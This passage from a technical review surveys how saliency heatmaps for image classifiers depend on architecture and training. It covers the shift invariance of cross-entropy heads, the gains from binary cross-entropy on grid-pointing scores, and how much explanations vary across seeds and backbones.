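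Localisation and faithfulness scores can also rank methods differently on a single architecture, ConvNeXt. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) builds a separate reconstruction of the image for each class and uses its strength at each pixel as a heatmap. On ConvNeXt-Base, this method had better insertion and deletion scores than Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM (a gradient-free variant), but Score-CAM's maps overlapped best with the objects' outlines. If a network relies on only a small part of a bird, a faithful map should not cover the whole bird.

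*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests generality more directly. Its method searches for a soft mask that keeps enough of the image to preserve a chosen quantity, such as the class probability. The experiments covered two sizes of ConvNeXt and five vision transformers, and the results on ConvNeXt-Tiny were similar to those on transformers. This is promising for methods that do not depend on one kind of layer, but it concerns a single method.

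### How the head's training changes the heatmap

Networks with the same architecture can still differ in how they were trained. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, isolated one part of training by freezing a backbone and training only new heads on it. The usual loss for this is cross-entropy, which depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities. If the same number δ is added to every logit, these probabilities do not change:

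exp(s_c + δ) / sum of exp(s_k + δ) = [exp(δ) × exp(s_c)] / [exp(δ) × sum of exp(s_k)] = exp(s_c) / sum of exp(s_k)

Adding the same vector v to every class's weights in a linear head produces such a shift. Every logit changes by v · a, where a is the vector of features from the backbone. This amount may differ between images, but it is the same for all classes in any one image. Infinitely many heads therefore give the same predictions and cross-entropy loss.

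Suppose a backbone returns two features, one that responds to a bird's neck and has a value of 2, and one that responds to water and has a value of 1. The table compares two heads, the second of which adds (0, 3) to both sets of weights.

| | Original head | Shifted head |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for "goose" | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Weights for "swan" | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Logits for "goose" and "swan" | 2 and 1 | 5 and 4 |
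| Probability of "goose" | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contributions of neck and water to the "goose" logit | 2 and 0 | 2 and 3 |

The neck accounts for the whole logit with the original head, but the water contributes more than the neck with the shifted head, even though the network makes the same prediction with the same confidence.

Gairola and colleagues built two heads with identical predictions on a real network and used LRP to explain the class "bighorn", a wild sheep. They scored the explanations with the grid pointing game, which measures the share of positive relevance that falls on the correct picture in a grid. One head scored 65.7 per cent and the other 11.9 per cent.

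This weakens the assumption that users of post-hoc explanations can ignore how a network was trained. A method needs only the finished network and an input, and both heatmaps can be correct for their own logits. But a heatmap of a logit may not be the only explanation of the prediction, because many different logits give the same probabilities. A poor heatmap also doesn't show that the backbone relies on the wrong features, since the head alone may be responsible.

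Binary cross-entropy, which B-cos networks also use, removes this freedom because it treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In the example, if the correct class is "goose", adding 3 to both logits raises this loss from 1.44 to 4.02, because the wrong class, "swan", gets a much higher probability. The loss therefore discourages the head from giving every class credit for the same features.

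The effect on heatmaps was large. The table shows the average grid score, in per cent, for LRP on ResNet-50 backbones. MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO train on images without labels, and CLIP trains on images with captions.

| Training of the backbone | Head trained with cross-entropy | Head trained with binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |

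The choice of loss mattered more than how the backbone was trained. Heads trained with binary cross-entropy also gave more compact heatmaps, and their predictions were more stable when Gairola and colleagues deleted the least relevant pixels first. However, Grad-CAM and gradient times input improved consistently only on B-cos networks.

Vision transformers also showed gains, but they varied widely. For one method designed for transformers, the grid score rose by 4.4 to 15.7 points, depending on how the backbone was trained. Attention rollout gained 0.4 to 4.8 points, which is puzzling because standard rollout uses only the backbone's attention weights, and a new head can't change those. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from details of the test.

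The type of head also affects the scores. On a standard DINO backbone, replacing the linear head with a three-layer B-cos head raised the grid score of integrated gradients from 70 to 89 per cent and accuracy from 70.6 to 73.1 per cent. Ordinary three-layer heads lowered the grid score on ImageNet.

Retraining the head, like B-cos conversion, cannot explain a prediction that the original classifier has already made. To explain such a prediction, a user can instead choose the log-odds of the class as the target output. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the log-odds unchanged, so any implementation-invariant method gives the same scores for both heads. In the example, the neck contributes 2 and the water −1 to the log-odds of "goose" with either head.

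These results also complicate comparisons between architectures. Nishankar and colleagues and Hesse and colleagues both started from networks trained by others. If the losses or training recipes differed, part of an apparent difference between architectures may come from training.

### Repeated training and different training methods

Retraining with another random seed can also change a heatmap. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten heads on each of six frozen backbones to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. The ten heads for each backbone differed in their seed and in their random split of the 1,367 images. Re Depaolini and Hasson explained the heads' predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method.

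Several backbones predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80 per cent of the best result that noise in the ratings allowed. The two VGG networks did so mostly by tracking image quality, so Re Depaolini and Hasson gave those networks' heatmaps little weight. Among the other successful backbones, different heads on the same backbone usually produced similar heatmaps, but heatmaps from different backbones agreed only weakly.

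This disagreement means that a heatmap for one network is poor evidence about another network, or about the people whose ratings both networks predict. Each heatmap could still be faithful to its own network, because networks can make similar predictions from different parts of an image.

Freezing may explain much of the stability within each backbone. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares explanations from separately trained models with nearly equal accuracy, using only pairs that predict the same class for the same input. Relevance scores, computed with gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP, often differed markedly between models that started from different random weights. Including less accurate models barely changed the level of agreement, particularly on images, so the disagreement was not confined to the weaker models.

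Some training methods change heatmaps in a more predictable direction. Adversarial training, for example, trains a network on images altered to cause mistakes, so that small changes to an image affect its predictions less. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports that this concentrates gradient heatmaps on fewer pixels but can make them less stable relative to changes in the output. Smoothing the network's feature maps during training restored much of the stability and kept most of the concentration.
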